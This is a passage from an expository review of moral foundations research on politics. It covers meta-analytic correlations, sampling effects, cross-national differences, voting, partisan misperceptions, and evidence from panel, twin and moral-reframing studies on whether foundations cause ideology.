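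The context scores are less impressive given the words they are based on. The two care scores are based only on "war" and words beginning with "violen". Most of the 78 Unitarian uses of "war" were about Iraq. None of the 18 Baptist uses were, and they tended to describe a war between heaven and hell. A Baptist preacher who never mentioned Iraq might still have been compassionate. The fairness words included "justified", which in Protestant theology usually means forgiven by God. "Father" counted towards authority, and "holy" and "sin" towards sanctity. Baptists would use all of these words more than Unitarians even if the two churches voted the same way.

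In 2020 Jeremy Frimer reported two larger replications of the sermon study and six extensions to politics, the media and organizations. On average only 30 percent of the original results held up, and the effects were about 38 times smaller. When Frimer combined the data, conservatives used slightly more authority words (*r* = 0.05) and sanctity words (0.14), but slightly fewer loyalty words (−0.08). They hardly differed from liberals on care or fairness. Counting words is a crude method, and Frimer's result doesn't refute the questionnaire studies. But it removes most of the support they had seemed to get from the sermon study, the only one of the four studies that didn't rely on people's answers to researchers' questions.

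### How well can you guess someone's politics?

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) combined the studies in which people completed the MFQ and placed themselves on a political scale. It covered 605 results from 89 samples totaling 33,804 people, plus another 192,870 people from YourMorals.org. It found the same basic differences between liberals and conservatives, but they varied more between samples and political cultures than earlier researchers had thought.

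More than half of those samples came from the United States. *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) therefore combined 175 samples from elsewhere, covering 96,851 people in 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Most of the studies date from 2020 or earlier. The average correlations were similar to those that Kivikangas's team had found, and Castilla-Estévez saw no sign that they were inflated because weak results had gone unpublished. A positive correlation means that people with higher scores were more conservative or right-wing.

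| | Average correlation | Variation shared with politics | Correct guesses | Likely range across populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% | 55% | −0.41 to 0.12 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | 58% | −0.51 to 0.06 |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 59% | 0.00 to 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 63% | 0.08 to 0.63 |
| Sanctity | 0.36 | 13% | 62% | 0.06 to 0.61 |

The column of correct guesses answers a practical question. Suppose you know only whether a stranger's authority score is above or below the median, and have to guess which half of the political scale the stranger is on. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance of being right is

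1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where *r* is the size of the correlation and the angle is in radians. Authority, the best single clue, gives 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin. Knowing someone's care score barely helps. Combining the foundations would do better, but even if the combination correlated with politics at 0.5, about one guess in three would be wrong.

The correlations are large enough to matter when millions of people vote, but far too small to justify judging one person's moral character by their party.

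The last column gives the range in which about 95 percent of populations should fall, based on how much the results varied between samples. Authority and sanctity should be associated with conservatism almost everywhere, but in some populations care should be unrelated to politics or associated with conservatism.

### Who fills in the questionnaire

Kivikangas's team and Castilla-Estévez found stronger correlations on YourMorals.org, where people choose to take part, than elsewhere. After allowing for several other differences between samples, Castilla-Estévez estimated that correlations from the site were higher by about 0.12 for loyalty, 0.14 for sanctity and 0.17 for authority. In many countries, people could take part only if they could answer in English, and those people may be closer to American political culture than their compatriots.

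Interest in politics explains part of the gap. Kivikangas wrote in an essay for SPSP that people on opposite sides of the political divide are more alike when they care less about politics. Researchers who recruit political enthusiasts will therefore exaggerate how far apart ordinary voters are.

In a telephone survey of 1,001 people chosen to represent the American population, conservatives and liberals differed in the predicted direction on every foundation, but usually by less than the volunteers at Project Implicit did. The gap in the relevance of care was 0.34 points, compared with 0.57 among the volunteers, and the gap in agreement with the sanctity statements was 0.82, compared with 1.41. The telephone survey used a shorter questionnaire, so the figures are not perfectly comparable.

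Race makes a bigger difference. In 2016 Don Davis and colleagues reported that, in two samples, the binding foundations were more weakly linked to conservatism among Black Americans than among white Americans. They suggest, as quoted in the moral psychology lecture slides *The Argument and Some Objections*, that some questions may mix up moral foundations with religiosity or racial identity. Kivikangas's team found that among Black and Hispanic people with little interest in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ on the foundations at all.

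American history makes this less surprising. Black Americans are on average more religious than white Americans and vote overwhelmingly for Democrats. A Black churchgoer may value chastity and respect her elders, as many white conservatives do, and still support the party that passed the civil rights laws. The claim that liberals have low binding scores therefore applies mainly to white liberals, who made up most of the early samples.

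### Which kind of conservative?

Kivikangas's team found that the binding foundations were more strongly linked to social conservatism than to economic conservatism. People who call themselves conservative may be so in only one of these ways. One might want lower taxes and legal abortion, while another might want a generous welfare state and more religion in schools.

Results also depend on how the political scale is labelled. In one study, Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja gave a representative sample of Finns both a liberal–conservative scale and a left–right scale. Conservative Finns scored higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but conservatism had practically no relation to care or fairness. The left–right scale was related to every foundation except sanctity.

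Castilla-Estévez compared samples from many countries and found no significant difference between the two kinds of label. The Finnish result deserves more weight on this point because the same people answered both questions. Separate samples differ in many other ways that could hide the effect of the label.

Kivikangas's team found larger political differences in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they could compare. Even in New Zealand, a 2014 study by Davies, Sibley and Liu found only weak links between conservatism and care or fairness. Latvia differed most from the American pattern. Care was linked to conservatism there, and authority and sanctity were linked to the left. This may be partly because many older Latvians grew up under Soviet rule, when the established authorities were communist.

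Castilla-Estévez also tested whether national culture explains such differences, partly with scores based on the long-running World Values Survey. The link between fairness and left-wing politics was stronger in countries where people put more emphasis on self-expression. The link between sanctity and conservatism was weaker in more traditional countries, plausibly because nearly everyone there values sanctity, whatever their politics. But none of the measures of culture helped to explain the results for care or loyalty, and relatively few samples came from Asia. In South Korea, left and right disagree partly about how to deal with North Korea, and people's views on that may have little to do with sanctity or care.

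Other questionnaires also link conservatism to respect for authority. Van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, in *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, used questions based on Curry's theory of cooperation in the United States, Denmark, the Netherlands and an international online sample. Conservatism consistently went with valuing deference. Since Curry's list of moral values differs from Haidt's, this is some evidence that the link isn't just a result of the MFQ's wording.

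The results for fairness are very different on the MFQ-2, which separates equality from proportionality. When its developers used all six scores together to predict political views, equality had the strongest link with the left (−0.57) and authority had the strongest link with the right (0.55). Proportionality was also linked with the right (0.30), as Haidt's later account of fairness would predict.

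People who agree with everything can also blur the results. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes a study of 425 Portuguese adults in which researchers subtracted each person's overall average from their score on each foundation. If someone averages 4 and scores 4.5 on care, the adjusted care score is 0.5. The adjusted scores showed a clearer political pattern than the raw ones, with liberals giving priority to care and fairness and conservatives to the binding foundations. This supports the view that the two sides differ in their priorities, but the adjustment also means that anyone with high adjusted scores on some foundations must have low ones on others, even if they care strongly about them all.

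### From foundations to votes

Party primaries are a harder test of the theory than general elections, because the candidates in each primary are politically close. Ekins and Haidt (2016), in *Donald Trump supporters think about morality differently than other voters. Here’s how*, used a November 2015 survey of 2,000 Americans. The survey covered all six foundations, with fairness defined as proportionality, and which presidential candidate people liked best.

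Supporters of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders scored equally high on care. Scores on proportionality rose steadily from left to right and were highest among supporters of Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio. Rand Paul's supporters put liberty far above everything else. Sanders's supporters also scored high on liberty, but this reflected their youth. Mike Huckabee's supporters scored highest on the binding foundations, but they cared more about compassion than most Republicans did.

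Ekins and Haidt then tested whether the foundations helped predict support for a candidate after accounting for age, sex, education, income, race and political ideology. Among Republicans, high binding scores combined with low care scores predicted support for Trump, and low proportionality predicted support for Jeb Bush. Among Democrats, Sanders's supporters stood out for low proportionality and low binding scores. No foundation significantly predicted support for Clinton.

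A single left–right scale misses some differences between these voters. Huckabee's and Trump's supporters were both on the right and both valued authority, but they differed in compassion. Some candidates had only a few dozen supporters in the survey, so their profiles are rough. One proportionality question asked whether society should let unsuccessful people fail and suffer the consequences. This is close to asking about welfare policy, so the answers could be expected to help identify Cruz's supporters. Ekins and Haidt noted that Trump's supporters were not extreme on any foundation, and suggested that his chances in the general election were better than many pundits thought.

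In work on general elections published in 2020, the economist Benjamin Enke compared how much people emphasize universalist values, which apply to everyone, with how much they emphasize communal values, which concern their own group. His index adds the care and fairness scores and subtracts the loyalty and authority scores. On the relevance ratings from the 2009 study, the average liberal would score 4.00 + 3.78 − 2.60 − 2.44 = 2.74, and the average conservative 3.43 + 3.11 − 2.72 − 2.88 = 0.94.

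Enke found that candidates did better where their moral language matched the values of local voters. Trump used more communal language than other recent nominees, and he outperformed earlier Republicans most in places with communal values. Americans had also become more communal over the previous decade, especially in rural areas. Much of the local data came from YourMorals.org, which over-represents political enthusiasts, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. But that bias can't easily explain why Trump in particular did better than earlier Republicans in communal counties.

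Uppsala University's *People’s moral compass is reflected in general elections* (2026) describes a large 2024 survey in 50 Swedish municipalities. The researchers had expected city dwellers to emphasize care and fairness more, but they found only small differences between types of municipality, in contrast to the rural divide in the United States. The largest differences were between voters for different parties. Left Party and Green voters emphasized care and fairness, while voters for the four parties behind the right-wing government's programme emphasized the binding foundations. Social Democratic voters were closest to the national average.

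The Swedish survey also found that people with strong binding foundations were more willing to defend their country, while those who trusted other people emphasized care and fairness. Lars Trägårdh, who led the project, points out that this fits poorly with the common view that trust makes citizens willing to fight. People with strong binding foundations were slightly less likely to vote, so a survey of voters alone would underestimate how common those values are.

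The left-right divide is too coarse to describe Swedish politics. *Beyond 'Liberals' and 'Conservatives'*, another study of Swedish voters, distinguishes nationalist from non-nationalist conservatives and progressive from non-progressive leftists. Differences in ideology, moral intuitions and worldview predicted which party people preferred, even after the researchers accounted for where people placed themselves on the left-right scale.

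### How each side imagines the other

Liberals and conservatives do differ, but by much less than they think. The 2,212 Americans in the second study of 2009 had also filled in parts of the questionnaire as they thought a "typical liberal" or a "typical conservative" would. Graham and colleagues compared these guesses with the answers that liberals and conservatives gave for themselves. The figures below are for the relevance ratings. A negative number means liberals scored higher, or people thought they would.

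| | Actual gap | Gap guessed by liberals | Gap guessed by moderates | Gap guessed by conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.57 | −1.78 | −0.97 | −0.58 |
| Fairness | −0.67 | −2.02 | −1.14 | −0.99 |
| Loyalty | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 0.43 | 1.09 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| Sanctity | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 1.53 |

Everyone correctly guessed the direction of the differences between liberals and conservatives, but nearly everyone exaggerated their size. Liberals exaggerated most overall, and their worst mistake was thinking that conservatives care very little about suffering and unfairness. They guessed that the gap between the two groups on the care foundation was about three times its actual size.

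People also had an exaggerated picture of their own side. Liberals thought the typical liberal cared less about loyalty, authority and sanctity than liberals actually did, and conservatives underestimated how much other conservatives cared about harm and fairness. Hostility between groups would explain why people think badly of their opponents, but not why they misjudge their own side in the same direction.

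Graham and colleagues argue that the theory explains why liberals did worst. A liberal who gives little weight to authority or sanctity may see no moral reason for a conservative policy that seems to hurt people, and conclude that conservatives don't mind hurting people. Conservatives, who use all five foundations, should find it easier to understand liberals.

The researchers also raise a simpler possibility. Conservatives who volunteer for studies on a university-run website may live among liberals and know them well, whereas a conservative from a small town might guess much worse. The conservatives' near-perfect guess about care is also less accurate when compared with the representative telephone survey. On the questions the two surveys shared, conservatives guessed a gap of 0.81, but the actual gap was 0.34. Liberals guessed 1.89, so they were still the least accurate.

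Across all the foundations and both surveys, people guessed that the typical liberal and the typical conservative differed by an average of 1.41 points, which is more than the actual difference between the most extreme liberals and conservatives (0.98). Ordinary liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57. The researchers included the extremes in the comparison because people might have taken "typical conservative" to mean a party-line conservative rather than an average one.

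The American divide also looks smaller when compared with differences between countries. *Putting Within-Country Political Differences in (Global) Perspective* compares Democrats and Republicans with citizens of nearly 40 countries and reports that the two parties' supporters are markedly closer in their views to each other than to people elsewhere.

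## Whether foundations cause political views

Conservatives score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but this doesn't show which came first, the politics or the moral concerns. For example, a conservative man who thinks children should respect their elders may have felt that way as a boy and later chosen the party that agreed with him. He may instead have got his politics from his father, then learned from other conservatives that respect for elders matters. Or he may always have hated disorder, which drew him to both conservatism and respect for elders.

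Moral foundations theorists have mostly assumed that foundations shape ideology. Some critics think ideology shapes the foundations people report, and others think another trait shapes both.

| | Foundations shape ideology | Ideology shapes reported foundations | A third trait shapes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surveys | Foundation scores predict later changes in ideology | Ideology predicts later changes in foundation scores | Neither predicts changes in the other once researchers allow for the trait |
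| Twins | Whatever makes twins alike in their foundations also makes them alike in ideology | Whatever makes twins alike in ideology also makes them alike in their foundations | The genes and upbringing behind the trait affect both |
| Experiments | Strengthening a foundation changes people's politics | Changing people's politics changes their foundation scores | Changing the trait changes both |

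More than one account could be true of the same person. Joe's respect for his elders might have made him a conservative, and his conservative friends might then have strengthened that respect. None of these accounts shows whether children ought to respect their elders.

### Surveying the same people again

The main evidence that ideology comes first is from *Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019), which used surveys that asked the same people about their politics and their moral foundations more than once. The samples were more than 1,000 participants in the American National Election Studies, more than 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks (Penn State, *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*). The studies lasted between 18 months and four years (*Party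 affiliations may drive morals, not vice versa*).

To compare the two directions, researchers use a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

- later foundation score = *a* × earlier foundation score + *b* × earlier ideology
- later ideology = *c* × earlier ideology + *d* × earlier foundation score

If *b* is large and *d* is close to zero, ideology helps predict changes in foundation scores, but foundation scores don't help predict changes in ideology. Hatemi's team found roughly this pattern. According to Penn State's account, ideology was two or three times better at predicting foundation scores than the reverse, and political attitudes were also more stable over time. In their own summary, the researchers were more cautious, claiming only "some evidence" that ideology is the better predictor. Hatemi also stressed that prediction doesn't prove causation.

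Measurement error could produce the same pattern. Suppose loyalty and ideology correlate at 0.5, and nobody changes on either between two surveys, so neither can have changed the other. If the ideology questions have a reliability of 0.9 and the loyalty questions 0.7, a cross-lagged model would still put *b* at about 0.14 and *d* at about 0.05. The first loyalty score measures a person's loyalty poorly, so knowing their ideology improves the prediction of their second loyalty score. Knowing their loyalty adds little to the prediction of their second ideology score, because the first ideology score is already accurate. The ratio of *b* to *d* is (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.9) = 3, so ideology appears to have three times as much effect as loyalty, although neither affected the other.

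Hatemi and colleagues knew about this objection, which others had raised against an earlier study by two of them. They report that poor instruments don't explain the earlier results. This weakens the objection, but moderate differences in reliability would still produce a ratio of about two or three. The most convincing evidence would come from models that estimate and remove the error in each questionnaire before comparing the two directions.

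These surveys also began when the participants were adults. If Joe's feelings about his elders made him a conservative at 16, a survey that starts when he is 40 will find his politics settled and unaffected by small changes in his loyalty score. Haidt similarly says in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that ideology is a "socially sticky" identity, so people who become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country, or value authority more after having children, won't necessarily change how they describe their politics.

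This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If foundations can change without ideology changing, adult surveys can provide little evidence for or against the claim that foundations shape ideology. Researchers would need to measure children's moral concerns before the children have political views, then follow them into adulthood. They would also need to measure the parents' politics, since children may learn moral concerns from conservative parents before they understand what conservatism is.

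### Two questions per foundation

The earlier study, *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017) by Kevin Smith, John Alford and others, tested the theory on Australian twins. It found that people's foundation scores varied substantially over time and that these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. It also found little evidence of genetic influence on the scores.

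Haidt had reviewed a draft of the study for another journal in 2014 and published his review when the article appeared online in 2016. He praised the design but thought the measurement was so poor that researchers could learn nothing about stability from the data and very little about heritability. The first survey, from around 2008, had only ten questions about the foundations, two for each, compared with 23 about ideology. Three of the ten were questions that he and his colleagues had dropped from the MFQ because they didn't improve its reliability. The second survey, from around 2010, used the 20-item version.

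To show how much this mattered, Haidt scored 28,596 people from an older dataset in three ways. The correlations in the last column are absolute values.

| Questions per foundation | Average alpha | Average correlation with ideology |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 2 (as in the twin study) | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The fall in reliability alone would have reduced the correlation with ideology from 0.45 to about 0.38. The correlation fell to 0.29, so the two-question scales probably also measured something slightly different.

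Smith's team had defended the two-question scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-question versions. But the four-question versions included the same two questions. Haidt filled four columns with random numbers and found that the average of the first two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

He compared the study to tracking two mountains over two years, one through photographs and the other through drawings by his eight-year-old son. The mountain in the drawings would seem to have changed shape. This criticism is convincing for the twin study, but it applies less well to Hatemi's later paper, which also used other samples.

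### What twins can show

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any extra resemblance between identical twins comes from their genes. A simple estimate of heritability is therefore

2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

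Suppose identical twins' true levels of loyalty correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.3. Heritability is then 0.4. If researchers measure loyalty with a reliability of 0.53, random errors shrink the two correlations to about 0.27 and 0.16, and the estimate falls to 0.21. With 250 pairs of each kind, its standard error would be about 0.17, so the researchers couldn't rule out zero and might report little evidence that loyalty is heritable.

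The critics later reanalyzed their twin data, deliberately making choices that would inflate the genetic estimates. They got at most 14 percent from the ten-question version and 24 percent from the 20-question one, and models with no genetic influence fit just as well. The higher figure from the longer questionnaire fits Haidt's objection, though 24 percent is still low. The critics did find genetic influence in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020), where they used answers to moral dilemmas instead of the MFQ.

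Zakharin and Bates (2022) reported much higher figures from two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. They estimated the heritability of the broad factors behind the scores, a method that excludes much of the random error in individual answers. Heritability was 49 percent for the individualizing factor and 66 percent for the binding factor. They also found separate genetic influences on care, fairness and sanctity, but not on loyalty or authority. Their results are better evidence for two broad heritable tendencies than for five distinct ones.

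None of this shows that foundations shape ideology. Political attitudes are heritable too, so if ideology shaped people's answers about loyalty, those answers would also be heritable. Twin data could help show which causes the other, but only if genes and upbringing contribute differently to loyalty and ideology. Suppose loyalty correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, while ideology correlates at 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose also that people's loyalty correlates at 0.4 with their own ideology, entirely because one causes the other.

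| Correlation between one twin's loyalty and the other's ideology | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|
| If loyalty causes ideology | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| If ideology causes loyalty | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |

The differences are small, so researchers would need thousands of pairs and reliable measures. A third trait could also produce either pattern. In 2012 Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Hatemi argued from twin data that personality doesn't cause political attitudes and that the two are related mostly because the same genes affect both. Foundations and political views could be related in a similar way.

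### Authoritarianism and social dominance

Political psychologists were studying two possible third traits long before moral foundations theory. Right-wing authoritarianism, as the psychologist Bob Altemeyer defined it, combines submission to established authorities, hostility towards people those authorities condemn, and attachment to conventional norms. Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. A person can have either trait without the other. For example, a devout villager may obey her priest in everything yet believe that all peoples are equal, while a businessman who mocks every convention may want his own ethnic group to remain dominant.

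Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi (2014) reported that authoritarianism and social dominance orientation account for the political differences in foundation scores. Conservatives' higher scores on the binding foundations were associated with their greater authoritarianism, and liberals' higher scores on care and fairness were associated with their lower social dominance orientation.

To say that authoritarianism "accounts for" the link between conservatism and binding scores is a statistical claim. Suppose conservatism and binding scores correlate at 0.40, and authoritarianism correlates at 0.6 with conservatism and 0.7 with binding scores. Multiplying the last two figures gives 0.42, which is close to 0.40, so almost no link between conservatism and binding scores would remain among equally authoritarian people. But the same figures would result if binding concerns made people authoritarian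 and authoritarianism then made them conservative, if the influence ran the other way, or if authoritarianism caused both. Researchers can't tell which happened from the correlations alone.

The questionnaires also overlap, since authoritarianism scales and the MFQ's authority and sanctity items both cover obedience and traditional morality. Haidt could say that Jost's team measured the binding foundations twice under different names, and Jost could reply that moral foundations theorists gave authoritarianism a more flattering name. Much of this dispute is about description, but authoritarianism includes hostility towards people who break the rules, and a person can value authority without feeling that hostility. If such people are no more conservative than anyone else, that would support Jost's view. If they are more conservative, authoritarianism is not the whole explanation.

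### Empathy and the need for certainty

More basic traits avoid most of this overlap. For *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (2020), Michael Strupp-Levitsky, Jost and two colleagues surveyed 225 New York University students and 249 people on Mechanical Turk. They measured empathy, fear of death, enjoyment of hard thinking (called need for cognition), and need for closure, which is a dislike of uncertainty. These are the correlations with the two groups of foundations:

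| | Students: individualizing | Students: binding | Online sample: individualizing | Online sample: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| Need for closure | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Need for cognition | 0.09 | −0.32 | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| Fear of death | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.16 |

Dislike of uncertainty was less closely related to the binding foundations in the online sample than among the students. The traits together explained 8 percent of the variation in binding scores online, compared with 21 percent among the students.

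These traits explain very little of the link between the foundations and politics. If need for closure were the only reason binding scores correlate with conservatism, their correlation would equal the product of need for closure's correlations with each. Among the students, that product is 0.35 × 0.19 = 0.07, but the actual correlation was 0.37. In the online sample, the product is 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.02, but the actual correlation was 0.48. Fear of death had almost no relation to conservatism in either sample. So a need for certainty may be one reason some people value authority, but it can't be the main reason those people are conservative.

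The researchers say they were not testing a causal model. Their statistical model also included every possible path between the variables, so it would fit perfectly whatever order the variables were in. They offer two interpretations. A need for certainty might produce moral concerns that then shape ideology, or it might shape ideology first, and people then adopt moral concerns to match. Moral foundations theorists could accept the first with little change to their theory, because a foundation can influence politics even if something else influences how strongly a person feels it. The second would contradict their explanation of ideology, but not their claim that people moralize loyalty and sanctity.

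Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues lean towards the second, and add that the motives behind the binding foundations may be "amoral if not immoral". Their data can't establish that, because a judgment motivated by fear or empathy may be right or wrong.

Evidence from real threats is more useful, because a sudden event can't result from people's existing politics. Julie Van de Vyver and colleagues compared two representative British samples, one surveyed shortly before the London bombings of July 2005 and one shortly after. After the attack, support for loyalty was higher and support for fairness was lower, mainly among liberals, who also became more prejudiced against Muslims and immigrants. Threat can therefore change what people say about the foundations within weeks. But different people answered each time, and the result doesn't show whether the new moral concerns caused the prejudice or the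 other way round.

### Arguing in the other side's terms

Experiments can test causes more directly. The best known in this area use moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of the other side's moral concerns. For example, a liberal who wants conservatives to support universal healthcare might argue that uninsured people spread disease, rather than that the current system is unfair.

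Few people reframe their arguments unprompted. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Only 9 percent appealed to conservative values, while 69 percent appealed to liberal ones. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) notes that even a cash prize for persuasiveness made little difference. People may not think of reframing or know how to do it. Others object to it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to use moral reframing*, trace this opposition to concerns about integrity, since a person who reframes may be using an argument they don't find persuasive themselves.

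Feinberg and Willer then tested whether reframed arguments were persuasive. Conservatives were more favourable to universal healthcare after reading about disease and contamination than after reading about fairness. They were also more favourable to same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals became more favourable to military spending when they read that the armed forces help poor people and minorities get ahead.

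*Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) describes two experiments with 4,138 people. A fictional presidential candidate won more support from conservatives and moderates when he presented his left-wing economic programme in terms of patriotism, family and tradition.

In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) thought that the early experiments had tested the wrong hypothesis. If conservatives care about all five foundations, arguments about care and fairness should persuade them as well. They asked 375 people for their opinions on nine issues, such as pornography and police violence, before and after showing some of them short arguments. As predicted, arguments about care and fairness changed the opinions of both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and sanctity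 changed only those of conservatives.

This fits earlier research by Strimling and others on 74 moral issues over 44 years. The degree to which care and fairness arguments favoured one side of an issue explained more than half of the variation in how fast public opinion changed, while binding arguments explained little.

### Why some experiments find nothing

Other researchers have found no benefit. *The Poverty of Moral Foundation Messaging* (Hawkins, Karpowitz and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that reframing political issues and positions changed support for them among liberals or conservatives. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated a 2016 experiment, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, in two studies. Appeals to conservative values didn't narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment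 in either study. *Republican Pushback on Patriotism-Linked COVID-19 Vaccine Messages* even found resistance to the messages in an experiment on 3,058 Republicans.

The findings may conflict partly because researchers compare reframed messages with different things. Suppose conservatives rate a climate policy at 4.0 out of 7 after reading no message, 4.0 after a patriotic message and 3.7 after a message about fairness. The patriotic message would look effective compared with the fairness message, even though it did no better than no message. *Green and Good?* (2024), an experiment on climate messages with 715 Americans, found something like this. Messages that matched people's foundations didn't increase support for climate policy or seem more effective to them, but mismatched messages seemed less effective. The study had five kinds of moral message, so on average at most about 143 people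 saw each kind. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.33 or more, and a few sentences of argument may well have a smaller effect.

Messages can also appeal to values that their recipients don't hold strongly. Researchers often send every conservative the same appeal to sanctity or loyalty, though a person's politics is a poor predictor of their foundation scores. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tailored climate messages to the value that each of 3,455 participants held most strongly. They conclude that reframing works when researchers don't misjudge people's values.

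A reframed message may also persuade people for reasons other than its moral appeal. An argument that uninsured people spread disease appeals to sanctity, but it also gives a selfish reason to insure them, so readers it persuades may just be afraid of getting ill. Jansson and Strimling reduced this problem by using nine issues and arguments of similar length, but each pair of arguments still made different factual claims. The review *Framing Morality* finds that results depend on both the audience and the issue, and that non-moral appeals are sometimes just as persuasive or more so. The evidence suggests that reframing sometimes helps a little, and that the early successes made it look more dependable than it is.

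### What persuasion shows about causes

Even if reframing an argument reliably changed people's views of a single policy, that wouldn't show that foundations made them liberal or conservative. A conservative who comes to support universal healthcare because of an argument about disease is usually still a conservative.

A patriotic argument may also persuade conservatives because it sounds as though it comes from their own side, without involving a moral foundation. In 2003 Geoffrey Cohen showed that students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party they were told supported it, and hardly by how generous it was. If patriotic language works as a sign of party, its success is evidence for the influence of political loyalty. Jansson and Strimling's study is more informative because they found that people's foundation scores predicted which arguments would move them, even after allowing for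 ideology. This suggests that the scores measure something more than political identity. But the researchers couldn't assign people to have strong or weak foundations, so some other trait may explain the result.

Experiments that fail to change people's political views are equally hard to interpret. Most American adults have heard arguments about healthcare for years, so reading one more paragraph may not change their minds even if their moral concerns originally shaped their views.

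A better test of whether ideology shapes foundations would use an event that changes the politics of randomly chosen people, as the American draft lottery of 1969 did. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that young men whose birthdays made them likely to be sent to Vietnam became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safer birthdays, and that some of these differences lasted for decades. If researchers had also measured the men's foundations, they could have checked whether sanctity scores fell along with conservatism. Sanctity would be a better test than authority or loyalty because the threat of being drafted could have changed a man's feelings about obeying his government regardless of its effect on the rest of his politics.
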